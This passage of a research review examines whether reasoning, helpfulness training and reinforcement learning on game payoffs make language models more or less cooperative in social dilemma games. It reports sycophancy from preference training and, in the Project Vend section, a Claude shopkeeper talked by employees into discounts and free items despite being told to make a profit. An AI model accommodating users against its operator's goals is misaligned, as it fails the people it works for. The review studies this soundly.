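*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) is a major source of the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps 100 points or contributes them to a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. Contributors therefore get back only 50 points from their own contribution, but the group earns the most when everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent of trials when it had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

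Li and Shirado then compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96, and its thinking version in 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, going from 100 to 96 with thinking switched on. DeepSeek's V3 already cooperated in only 3 trials, and its reasoning model R1 in none.

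These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about reciprocity, because a conditional cooperator has good reason to defect when there is no next round. Li and Shirado's prompt described later interaction as uncertain, but it gave no particular reason to expect any.

The generosity of the non-reasoning models also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated when Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving points to a partner. It defected in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' single-round trials, where the options were labelled L and R and the prompt ruled out further interaction.

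In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a three-player public goods game in which, again, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. They asked it to reason before answering and told it to maximise its own points, and it withheld its contribution about 80 per cent of the time. The same model thus went from almost always contributing to rarely contributing, a change about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

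The more recent models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this differs from the finding that stronger reasoners cooperate less, though their study is sometimes grouped with those reporting it. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, so even models that answer immediately have learned to defect.

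### Reasoning in groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game with seven agents and fifteen rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. It could also join an institution whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero.

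The results for o3-mini, another reasoning model, complicate this picture. Users can set how much it reasons before it answers, and its average contribution rose with that setting, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the trend is tentative. At high effort, the agents still earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, probably because they punished each other so often.

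The collapse of o1-mini and the rise of o3-mini are weak evidence about reciprocity between two players. Withholding cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the partner who defected, but in a group it also hurts everyone who contributed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave the agents new identifiers in every round, so an agent could punish a free rider immediately but not recognise it later.

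Li and Shirado kept the same four players together for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 gradually cooperated more, while GPT-4o cooperated less. So o1 responded to the cooperation around it, but not enough to prevent the group's overall cooperation from declining.

### Reasoning with the same partner

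Reasoning is more likely to lead to cooperation in two-player games with an uncertain ending. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 100 and the partner got 10. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation under these payoffs if the probability of another round is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. The prompt stated the probability of another round, which was 0, 0.5 or 0.75.

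With a 0.75 chance of another round after each one, games last four rounds on average, and self-interested players have good reason to cooperate. Yet o1 cooperated in only 4.3 per cent of rounds and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.8 per cent. Retaliation cannot explain these rates. A player that opened every game with cooperation and then always defected would cooperate in about a quarter of rounds, so these models must almost never have cooperated in the first round. This is better evidence against early reasoning models than any single-round result, because defection was not the only sensible choice here.

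Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, cooperated at a high rate that barely changed with the probability of another round. It cooperated in 66 per cent of rounds under the same conditions and in 62 per cent when that probability was zero. Among people in the experiment that Zheng and colleagues copied, cooperation rose from 9 per cent to 38 per cent as the probability increased from 0 to 0.75.

Newer models seem to make better use of repetition. *CoopEval* includes a repeated version of each of its four games, in which the same players continue with probability 0.8 after every round and see the last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Models averaged 0.07 in single-round games and 0.59 in repeated games, even though every model was prompted to maximise its own points.

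In a simulated population where better-scoring models became more common, the average score rose to 0.99 in repeated games and fell to 0.02 in single-round games. Selection for self-interest thus favoured cooperation only when partners met again.

*CoopEval* also compares Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. With repetition, the model scored 0.63 when it reasoned and 0.65 when it did not, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. These scores are payoffs rather than cooperation rates, so they depend partly on what partners did, but they show no sign that reasoning weakened the model's ability to sustain cooperation.

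Cooperation dropped sharply when the models got a new partner in every round, even though each model could see how its current partner had treated others and could still reward a good record. The average score fell to 0.32, and to 0.23 when the models also saw the records of their partner's previous partners. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Gemini 3 Flash did poorly here with or without reasoning. What these models have learned about returning favours apparently doesn't extend very well to rewarding favours done to a third party.

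In Affonso's games of known length, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. We would expect this foresight from a model that reasons about the future. But GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47 per cent to 1.5 per cent between the same rounds, and OpenAI did not train that model to reason at length, so a model can behave this way without reasoning training.

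### Thinking longer and being trained to reason

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas thinking before an answer only gives the model more text to work from. The two often occur together, but researchers can study them separately by asking a conventional model to write out its reasoning, or by turning off thinking in a model that has had reasoning training.

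The table shows cooperation rates for the closest comparisons. The rates are comparable only within a row because the games and partners differ between rows. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model. In the rows marked “off and on”, the only intended difference is whether the model thinks before it answers.

| Models | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
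| GPT-4o and o1 | One round | 95% | 16% | Li and Shirado |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Four rounds on average | 36.6% | 4.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version | One round | 96% | 3% | Li and Shirado |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | One round | 3% | 0% | Li and Shirado |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Four rounds on average | 13.5% | 0.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Ten cooperation games | 31.0% | 36.6% | Affonso |
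| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | One round | 100% | 96% | Li and Shirado |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off and on | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% | Affonso |

Switching on a model's thinking never changed its cooperation rate by more than four percentage points. The large drops all come from comparisons between separately trained models, which suggests that reasoning training lowers cooperation. But thinking at answer time can lower it too. GPT-4o had no reasoning training of the kind that produced o1, yet its contributions to the public good fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. In the same game o1 contributed 20 per cent of the time, so thinking before answering could account for most of the gap between the two models.

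Reasoning training may have lowered a model's cooperation even if the model cooperates about as much with thinking on as with thinking off. Both settings use the weights that reasoning training produced, so the comparison would show no difference if training had lowered cooperation equally in both.

A more useful measure of reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. In Affonso's data, this gap was 63 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 64 with it, and 43 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and just under 44 with it. Thinking slightly reduced both models' cooperation after either kind of move, so they became a little less generous but no less reciprocal.

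The DeepSeek models come closest to a test of reasoning training itself, and their results are mixed. R1 cooperated less than V3 in Zheng and colleagues' short games but more in Affonso's, most of which lasted ten rounds. The longer games may have given R1 more reason to cooperate, although nobody has tested this by varying only the length. R1 was also less reciprocal than V3 in Affonso's games. Its cooperation rate was 28 percentage points higher after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, compared with 46 points for V3. The gap was smaller mainly because R1 cooperated more often after a defection. As with Llama, pooling the ten games may account for part of that leniency.

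## Whether training for helpfulness makes models cooperate unconditionally

Companies train chat models to be helpful. A model that has learned to accommodate its users might also accommodate the other player in a game, and keep cooperating however badly that player behaves.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that people who compare answers during preference training often prefer those that agree with them, so the scoring system learns to treat agreement as a sign of a satisfied user. Reinforcement learning on those scores then teaches the model to agree even when the user is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

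Longer exchanges seem to make models more sycophantic. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether 200 statements were true. Extra turns of conversation, pressure from the user and repeated self-revision all gave the models more chances to drift towards agreement, and their accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The more capable models drifted further.

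*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies the argument to opponents as well as users. It proposes that a broadly agreeable agent has an incentive to concede early or accept the other side's framing, whether or not this is good strategy. On this account, a model could reason well and still concede too much.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that helpfulness toward users extends to opponents. In most game experiments, the opponent never speaks to the model. All the text comes from the experimenter, who acts as the user and often asks for as many points as possible. A model trained to help its user therefore has good reason to compete on that user's behalf. The hypothesis holds only if the model fails to distinguish the opponent from the user, or accommodates both.

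If training for helpfulness makes models cooperate unconditionally, they should cooperate nearly as often after a partner defects as after it cooperates. A high overall cooperation rate would not be enough to show this, because tit-for-tat also cooperates every time with a cooperative partner. Preference-trained models should also cooperate after defections more often than their base models. Much of that increase should appear during preference training, though instruction tuning may contribute because its example answers may be agreeable too.

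### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5

The game results that best fit the hypothesis come from older models. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games of 100 rounds in each setting. The prompt included the last ten rounds, the running scores and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run. The researchers also quizzed the models about the rules, past moves and scores, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

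A random opponent doesn't respond to the model's moves, so cooperating brings no later benefit and defecting is always the best move. A model that cooperates here has either misjudged its opponent or is giving points away.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40 per cent of rounds or fewer. Its cooperation rose steeply as opponents cooperated more often, and against those that cooperated in more than 70 per cent of rounds, Llama 2's play most resembled always cooperating. GPT-3.5 reacted less sharply to its opponent's cooperation rate. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it didn't cooperate fully even with one that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and nearly always with the one that never did.

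Llama 3's low cooperation rates fit its resemblance to grim trigger. Against an opponent that defects in one round out of ten, grim trigger cooperates for ten rounds on average, or about 10 per cent of a 100-round game, while tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 90 per cent of rounds.

Fontana and colleagues also measured how often each model retaliated immediately after an unprovoked defection, and how readily it returned to cooperation afterwards. When the opponent mostly defected, all three models retaliated often and seldom forgave, although GPT-3.5 was more moderate. Against opponents that defected less than 30 per cent of the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily and did not retaliate against many defections, while Llama 3 still rarely forgave.

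No model in the study was nice, retaliatory and forgiving in the same setting, the combination that makes tit-for-tat successful. But a year later Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found all three together in language models playing against 240 established strategies.

The evidence that training for helpfulness makes models cooperate unconditionally is therefore limited. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating after occasional defections, even though this lowered their own payoffs, but both cooperated much less with hostile opponents, so neither cooperated unconditionally. Llama 3's different behaviour is harder to explain, since Meta had used preference training on both Llama models. OpenAI had also used preference training on GPT-4, which Akata and colleagues found never cooperated again after a single defection.

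In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics*, Phelps and Russell (2023) described altruistic and selfish characters to GPT-3.5 in plain language and checked whether its moves fitted the role. They did to some extent, but the model adapted poorly when cooperation was supposed to depend on what the partner did. These preliminary results suggest that GPT-3.5 had no fixed habit of accommodating opponents, since it could play selfishly when asked.

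### Agents that run shops and trade

The clearest signs of excessive accommodation come from agents that deal with real people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit, and its customers were employees who could message it. They talked it into offering many discount codes and giving away several items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

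Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, but it mainly blamed inadequate tools and prompts. Some of the failures also don't look like excessive helpfulness. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind, whereas an agent that was simply eager to please would have ordered the drinks.

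For the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. It also made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting them. According to Anthropic's second report (2025), the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, although customers had also grown tired of asking for them.

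Anthropic also introduced a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But when the shopkeeper asked permission to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive approved about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so one copy of Claude was accommodating another, as we would expect if models accommodate whoever they deal with. Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful.

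The developer's suspicion deserves some weight, but nobody ran the shop with a comparable model that lacked helpfulness training. The setting also favours the hypothesis, because customers made requests in conversation, much as users do. Asking for a discount isn't clearly a defection, either. Project Vend is good evidence that people can talk a model into concessions, but weak evidence about how a model responds to an opponent's moves.

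Trade between agents resembles a game more closely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees, often in a very friendly tone. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and revealed in the same message that it could spend up to $5, which a hard bargainer would have concealed.

Some of this generosity may be poor bargaining. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, agents using Opus, Anthropic's larger model, earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying than agents using the smaller Haiku. Anthropic trains both models to be helpful, so the gap more likely reflects bargaining skill.

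*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) supports this reading. Agents in its bargaining experiments identified early and accurately what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. When only one side had this information, its concessions often brought less in return than the other side's. Sellers were also more accommodating than buyers, which a general wish to please would not explain.

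### Niceness without unconditional cooperation

Among recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a player can be very nice and still retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, it cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last, when it had nothing to gain later from cooperating. Yet, as its conditional rates showed, it cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If helpfulness training is responsible for its niceness, that training has not removed its readiness to retaliate. (Affonso's opening figure illustrates Opus with an example in which it cooperates after a defection, so the example is unrepresentative.)

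Models that always cooperate with each other may still be conditional cooperators. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran 50-round games between four instruction-tuned models. When asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models, cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. The smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. When a larger model played against it, both settled into defecting, and the averages imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds.

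Researchers can produce models that always cooperate by rewarding them for joint welfare, but ordinary helpfulness training doesn't seem to have this effect.

The hypothesis also predicts that tuned models will cooperate more than their base versions. *M-CARE* (2026) reports unbroken mutual cooperation in two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, but only 53 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that preference training can't be the whole explanation, which is premature because developers often use preference training on small models too. *M-CARE* recommends comparing base and tuned versions of the same model.

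*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in seven families of small open models, testing each family's base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played together for 200 rounds, with a prompt that gave a 99 per cent chance of another round. The game closest to the prisoner's dilemma had three players, each of whom could help the other two at its own expense. When the models could see the previous 40 rounds, base models helped about 54 per cent of the time, instruction-tuned versions 14 per cent and the further-trained versions 10 per cent. Both tuned versions also cooperated less than the base models in the other five two-choice games.

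The 54 per cent figure probably overstates how cooperative the base models were. It barely changed when the benefit to others fell by more than half, so these models may have been choosing almost at random. The games also don't isolate what happens after a defection. But a model that cooperated unconditionally would cooperate with its own copies, and the tuned models seldom did.

The last stage of training had one effect in the predicted direction. In single-round public goods games, the final versions contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the instruction-tuned ones, but this difference disappeared in repeated games. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from training for helpfulness, since the last stage in one of the seven families was reinforcement learning on mathematics.

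### Other explanations for cooperating with a defector

Sometimes a model cooperates with a defector because it has lost track of the game. When Fontana and colleagues paired Llama 2 with an opponent that always defected and showed it the full history, it switched to defection within about ten rounds, but gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating every time after round 50. When they showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. The second half of the first game, viewed alone, would therefore have looked like unconditional cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 returned to cooperation because of a combination of trouble with long prompts and a preference for positive words. Longer histories don't always increase cooperation. In Liu and colleagues' games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered the tuned models' cooperation by 8 to 11 points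 on average.

A model may also cooperate because it hasn't reasoned about the payoffs. Llama-3-70B cooperated with a copy of itself in every round when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked it only for a move, but defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced “Cooperate” and “Defect” with “Circle” and “Square”, the three larger models' cooperation with their own copies fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. The effect of these words may come from the original training text, since they also found an internal lean towards cooperation in the base version of Llama-3-8B, before any instruction tuning. Their claim that this lean matches how models play after reasoning is less convincing, because they count Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative in that condition when their own results show it defecting.

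Each explanation predicts a different effect on cooperation after a defection.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Predicted effect on cooperation after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training | Describe the opponent as the user | Rises, mainly in preference-trained models |
| Poor tracking of the history | State how often the opponent has defected | Falls |
| Weak reasoning | Let the model reason before it moves | Falls |
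| Prompt wording | Use neutral names for the moves | Falls |

A researcher could test all four changes separately in one experiment, using the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of a single model. Each version should receive the same recorded histories, some ending in a defection, because models that play live games create different histories. Changing the description of the opponent would be the most informative, since the other three explanations give no reason for it to matter.

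Liu and colleagues already have some of the data needed to test this. They gave all three versions of each model the same scripted histories, including one in which the model had always cooperated and its partners never had. Their main results average over 22 history conditions, so separate figures for this one would show whether tuning makes a model more likely to keep cooperating with partners who exploit it.

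A clear increase in unconditional cooperation after preference training would not show that the raters' preference for agreement had caused it. To test that, a researcher could give two copies of an instruction-tuned model different preference training. One would learn from ordinary ratings, and the other from a scoring system that penalises uncritical agreement, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes as a possible remedy for sycophancy. If the raters' preference for agreement is the cause, the first copy should become more willing than the second to cooperate with a partner that has just defected.

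## Training on game payoffs and on moral rules

Training for helpfulness scores a model on its answers to users, so any effect on reciprocity is incidental. Researchers who want a model to play a game in a particular way can score its moves instead. What the model learns then depends on the reward, the training partner, and whether a move gets credit for what happens in later rounds.

### From a move to an update

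Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

In each round of training, a program gives the model a prompt that includes both players' last moves, and the model answers with a label for one of the two available moves. The program then gets the partner's move, calculates the reward and writes both new moves into the next prompt. The model loses 6 points for an answer that isn't a legal move, so it soon learns to keep to the format.

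After every few rounds, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Tennant and colleagues used five rounds per update when the partner was a tit-for-tat program and three when it was another language model that was also learning. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, so a run against tit-for-tat contained only about 5,000 moves.

The algorithm is called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Without its refinements, each move changes the weights as follows:

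change in weights ∝ *A* × ∇ log π(move | prompt)

Here π is the probability the model gave to the move it made, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes that move more likely. *A* is the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward in that situation. Training makes the move more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model cooperates half the time, its reward is its own payoff, and its partner is cooperating in this round. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4, so the expected reward is 3.5. Cooperation has an advantage of −0.5 and defection an advantage of +0.5. The update makes defection more likely whichever move the model plays.

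PPO limits how much a single update can change the model. The standard set-up for language models also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's answers drift from those of the original model. The original model's behaviour therefore keeps some influence during training, most of all in situations where the reward doesn't favour either move.

A model trained this way learns only from situations that come up in play, so it practises responding to defection only if its partner defects.

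### Four rewards, one round at a time

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The first is the model's own payoff. The second, which they call utilitarian, is the joint payoff, the sum of both players' points. The name comes from the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. The third doesn't depend on points and subtracts 3 whenever the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. They call it deontological, after the view that some actions break a moral rule whatever their consequences. The fourth combines the model's own payoff with this penalty.

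With these payoffs, a player who defects instead of cooperating in a single round gains exactly 1 point and lowers the partner's score by exactly 3, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the result changes from 3 points each to 4 for the player and 0 for the partner. If the partner defects, it changes from 0 for the player and 4 for the partner to 1 each.

The table shows how much more reward the model gets in the current round by cooperating than by defecting.

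| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Joint payoff | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Penalty of 3 | +3 | 0 | Cooperate with a cooperator; either move against a defector |
| Own payoff plus penalty | +2 | −1 | Tit-for-tat |

Neither the agent's own payoff nor the joint payoff favours reciprocity by itself. Whatever the partner did last, defecting is better for the agent's own payoff and cooperating is better for the joint payoff. The penalty makes the partner's last move relevant, but gives no reason to choose either move after the partner defects. Only the agent's own payoff combined with the penalty gives a reason both to reward cooperation and to retaliate. Any penalty above 1 point would have this effect. With Axelrod's payoffs, where exploiting a cooperator gains 2 points,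 the penalty would have to be above 2.

A model can learn tit-for-tat this way without foresight, because when the reward is payoff plus penalty, cooperating with a cooperator is already the better move in the current round. A model that learned exactly this rule would still cooperate with a cooperative partner in a round it knew to be the last, and would have no reason to cooperate less as the game became more likely to end. That might make it a dependable partner, but it would fail the part of the stability test that measures whether a model responds to changed incentives.

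### What the models learned

Tennant and colleagues found that the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect against tit-for-tat, while the one trained on joint payoff always cooperated when tested after training. Both results match the table. The joint-payoff model cooperated even with partners who defected, so it had not learned to reciprocate.

During training, the penalty-trained model learned not to defect against a cooperator, as expected. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the reward did not require. At test, it mostly defected against partners who had just defected, so its behaviour looked much more like tit-for-tat.

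The zero in the table plausibly explains this. After a partner's defection, both moves get the same reward, so the reward favours neither. The model's response then depends on its original tendencies and on whatever carries over from the situation that the reward does cover. A model that learns to choose the cooperative label after a cooperative move may start to choose it after a defection too, because the same weights produce both answers. A change in the prompt or in the course of the game could then reverse its response to defection without breaking the rule. Tennant and colleagues rewarded only the half of tit-for-tat that applies after cooperation, so the retaliation at test is weak evidence that the penalty teaches reciprocity.

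Training against tit-for-tat adds to the difficulty, because once a model cooperates reliably, tit-for-tat stops defecting and the model rarely has a defection to answer. Even under the combined reward, which favours retaliation by only 1 point, the model has few chances to earn that point. A partner that sometimes defected at random would give the model more practice in responding to defection.

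Tennant and colleagues also show that a model that has learned a selfish strategy from training on its own payoff can unlearn it with further training on a moral reward.

### Why the payoff-trained model defects against tit-for-tat

Defecting is the best choice in a single round, but always defecting is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 15 points. A player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 8. The highest possible score is 16, from cooperating four times and defecting in the last round. The trained model therefore learned a strategy that earns half the maximum, even though its reward was its own points.

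A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation is at least as good whenever the next round counts for at least a third as much as the current one. If the updates gave later rounds more weight than that, the model should have learned to cooperate.

The updates probably did not count rewards from later answers when scoring an earlier one. Tennant and colleagues used PPO software from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a slightly earlier version, describes an update that takes a list of prompts, a list of answers and one score for each answer, and treats each prompt and answer as a separate case. The software has a setting for how much future reward counts, which defaults to full weight, but "future" here means only the later pieces of text within the same answer.

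If each score was the reward for that round alone, training did not penalize a defection for the retaliation it provoked. Suppose the model defects in round 1 and gets 4 points. The update makes defection more likely. In round 2, tit-for-tat retaliates, and the model gets 1 point if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. The lower score affects only the round 2 update, and the algorithm has already learned to predict a low score after a defection. Defecting again does better than that prediction, so the update reinforces it too, and the same happens in later rounds.

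This explanation is an inference from the software. Tennant and colleagues don't discuss credit for later rounds, and they may have added future rewards to each score before passing it to the trainer. But they define rewards round by round, and what their models learned fits the one-round table. A simple test would be to replace each score with the discounted sum of rewards from that round onward and change nothing else. If the explanation is right, the payoff-trained model should then learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

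A result from Piche and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on its own payoffs, including those from later rounds, against a fixed partner that reciprocated, and it learned to cooperate. They used a different model and algorithm, so this isn't a direct test of Tennant and colleagues' experiment. It does show that a language model can learn to cooperate from its own payoffs alone when its partner reliably reciprocates defection and the updates count later payoffs.

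### Self-play on own payoffs

Giving an agent credit for later rounds isn't enough to sustain cooperation when its partner is learning too. Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 8 billion weights, by having each play ten-round games against its own current version, using Axelrod's payoffs. Every model's average score started above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, and gradually fell to that level during training.

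The higher starting point shows that the models were not simply defecting before training, so the training removed some cooperation. That cooperation was not necessarily reciprocal, since two players who choose at random average 2.25 points with these payoffs.

The updates in these experiments took later rounds into account. Piche and colleagues scored each move by its discounted return, which is the reward in that round plus 0.9 times the next round's reward, 0.81 times the one after that, and so on to the end of the game. They then subtracted the average return in comparable games to get the advantage. Against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates has a return of about 19.5, counted from the first round, and one who always defects has about 10.5, so the same updates would strongly favour cooperation.

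A copy of an ordinary chat model may not reciprocate strongly enough to have this effect. Suppose the partner reacts only to the player's last move, and both are cooperating. If the player defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gains 2 points now. The partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 points to the player, or 2.7 after discounting. Defecting therefore raises the player's total discounted score unless it lowers the partner's probability of cooperating by at least 2/2.7, or about 74 percentage points.

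Tit-for-tat passes this test easily, because its probability of cooperating falls by 100 percentage points when the other player defects. Judging by their conditional cooperation rates in Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass too, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would not. Piche and colleagues trained different models, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how their models behaved at the start of self-play. Still, a model can reciprocate noticeably but not strongly enough to prevent this kind of training from reducing its cooperation.

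Self-play then pushes the model further toward defection. Both players share the same weights, so as the model learns to defect more often, its partner does too. The partner then has less cooperation to withdraw, so the model loses even less by defecting than before. Once both always defect, a player who tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and no cooperation in return, so the update makes cooperating less likely. The two copies would be better off if they both switched to cooperating, but each update is calculated with the partner's current strategy held fixed.

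Piche and colleagues found no difference in results when they made the length of the games random, which suggests that the fixed length did not cause the collapse.

A further experiment tested whether more varied partners would increase cooperation. The model played about half its games against earlier versions of itself, which should prevent it from adapting too closely to its latest habits. All three training runs still ended at 1.0 point a round, so variety alone did not increase cooperation in this game. When the training objective also included a term for the partner's interests and how well the model itself had recently done, the average rose to 2.96, close to full cooperation.

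The collapse also occurred outside the prisoner's dilemma. In another of Piche and colleagues' games, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each may value a given type of item much more than the other does. Both would do better over time if each item went to whoever values it more. The trained models instead learned to ask for the maximum of everything, including items worth little to them.

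In the third game, the players divide ten coins each round, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player knows only what the coins are worth to them, so the two exchange messages before each asks for a share. If both ask for all ten coins, they get five each, which earns one player 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. The roles change from round to round, so both players benefit from this in the long run.

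Models trained on their own payoffs ended up at 27.5. They truthfully told each other which side they were on, and then each asked for all the coins. Both players had the information they needed to cooperate, so the failure was not caused by poor communication. When Piche and colleagues trained the same kind of model on joint payoff instead, a pair averaged 49.9, so the models were also able to cooperate.

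In the two dividing games, all the models ended up playing greedily, but they got there differently. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while Llama and Gemma started low and moved straight to greedy play. This is fairly strong evidence that small chat models lose their cooperative habits when trained through self-play on their own payoffs, though it doesn't establish that much larger models would.

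### Teaching preferences from computed examples

Instead of having the model learn by trial and error, researchers can train it on examples of the answers they want. This is supervised fine-tuning, the same basic method as instruction tuning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used it to produce a self-interested version and a moral version of GPT-4o.

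Lu and colleagues trained on a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. A complete strategy specifies what to do as first mover, how to reply to cooperation and how to reply to defection. Lu and colleagues generated 400 sets of payoffs for each version, calculated the best strategy for each set, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce both the calculation and the answer.

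The calculations assume that other players behave like people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33 per cent of the time as first movers, 28 per cent in reply to cooperation and 11 per cent in reply to defection. In one example, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the partner 34. A self-interested second mover defects either way, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A first mover can expect 47.16 from cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and 43.72 from defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38). The model therefore learns to cooperate when it moves first and defect when it moves second.

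The moral version gives equal weight to the player's own expected payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. The second payoff represents Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. It differs from joint payoff because it depends on both players using the same whole strategy, including how they would respond to a defection.

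Lu and colleagues then tested each version 50 times on each of six sets of payoffs. The table compares the versions' average cooperation rates with those of the people in the earlier experiment.

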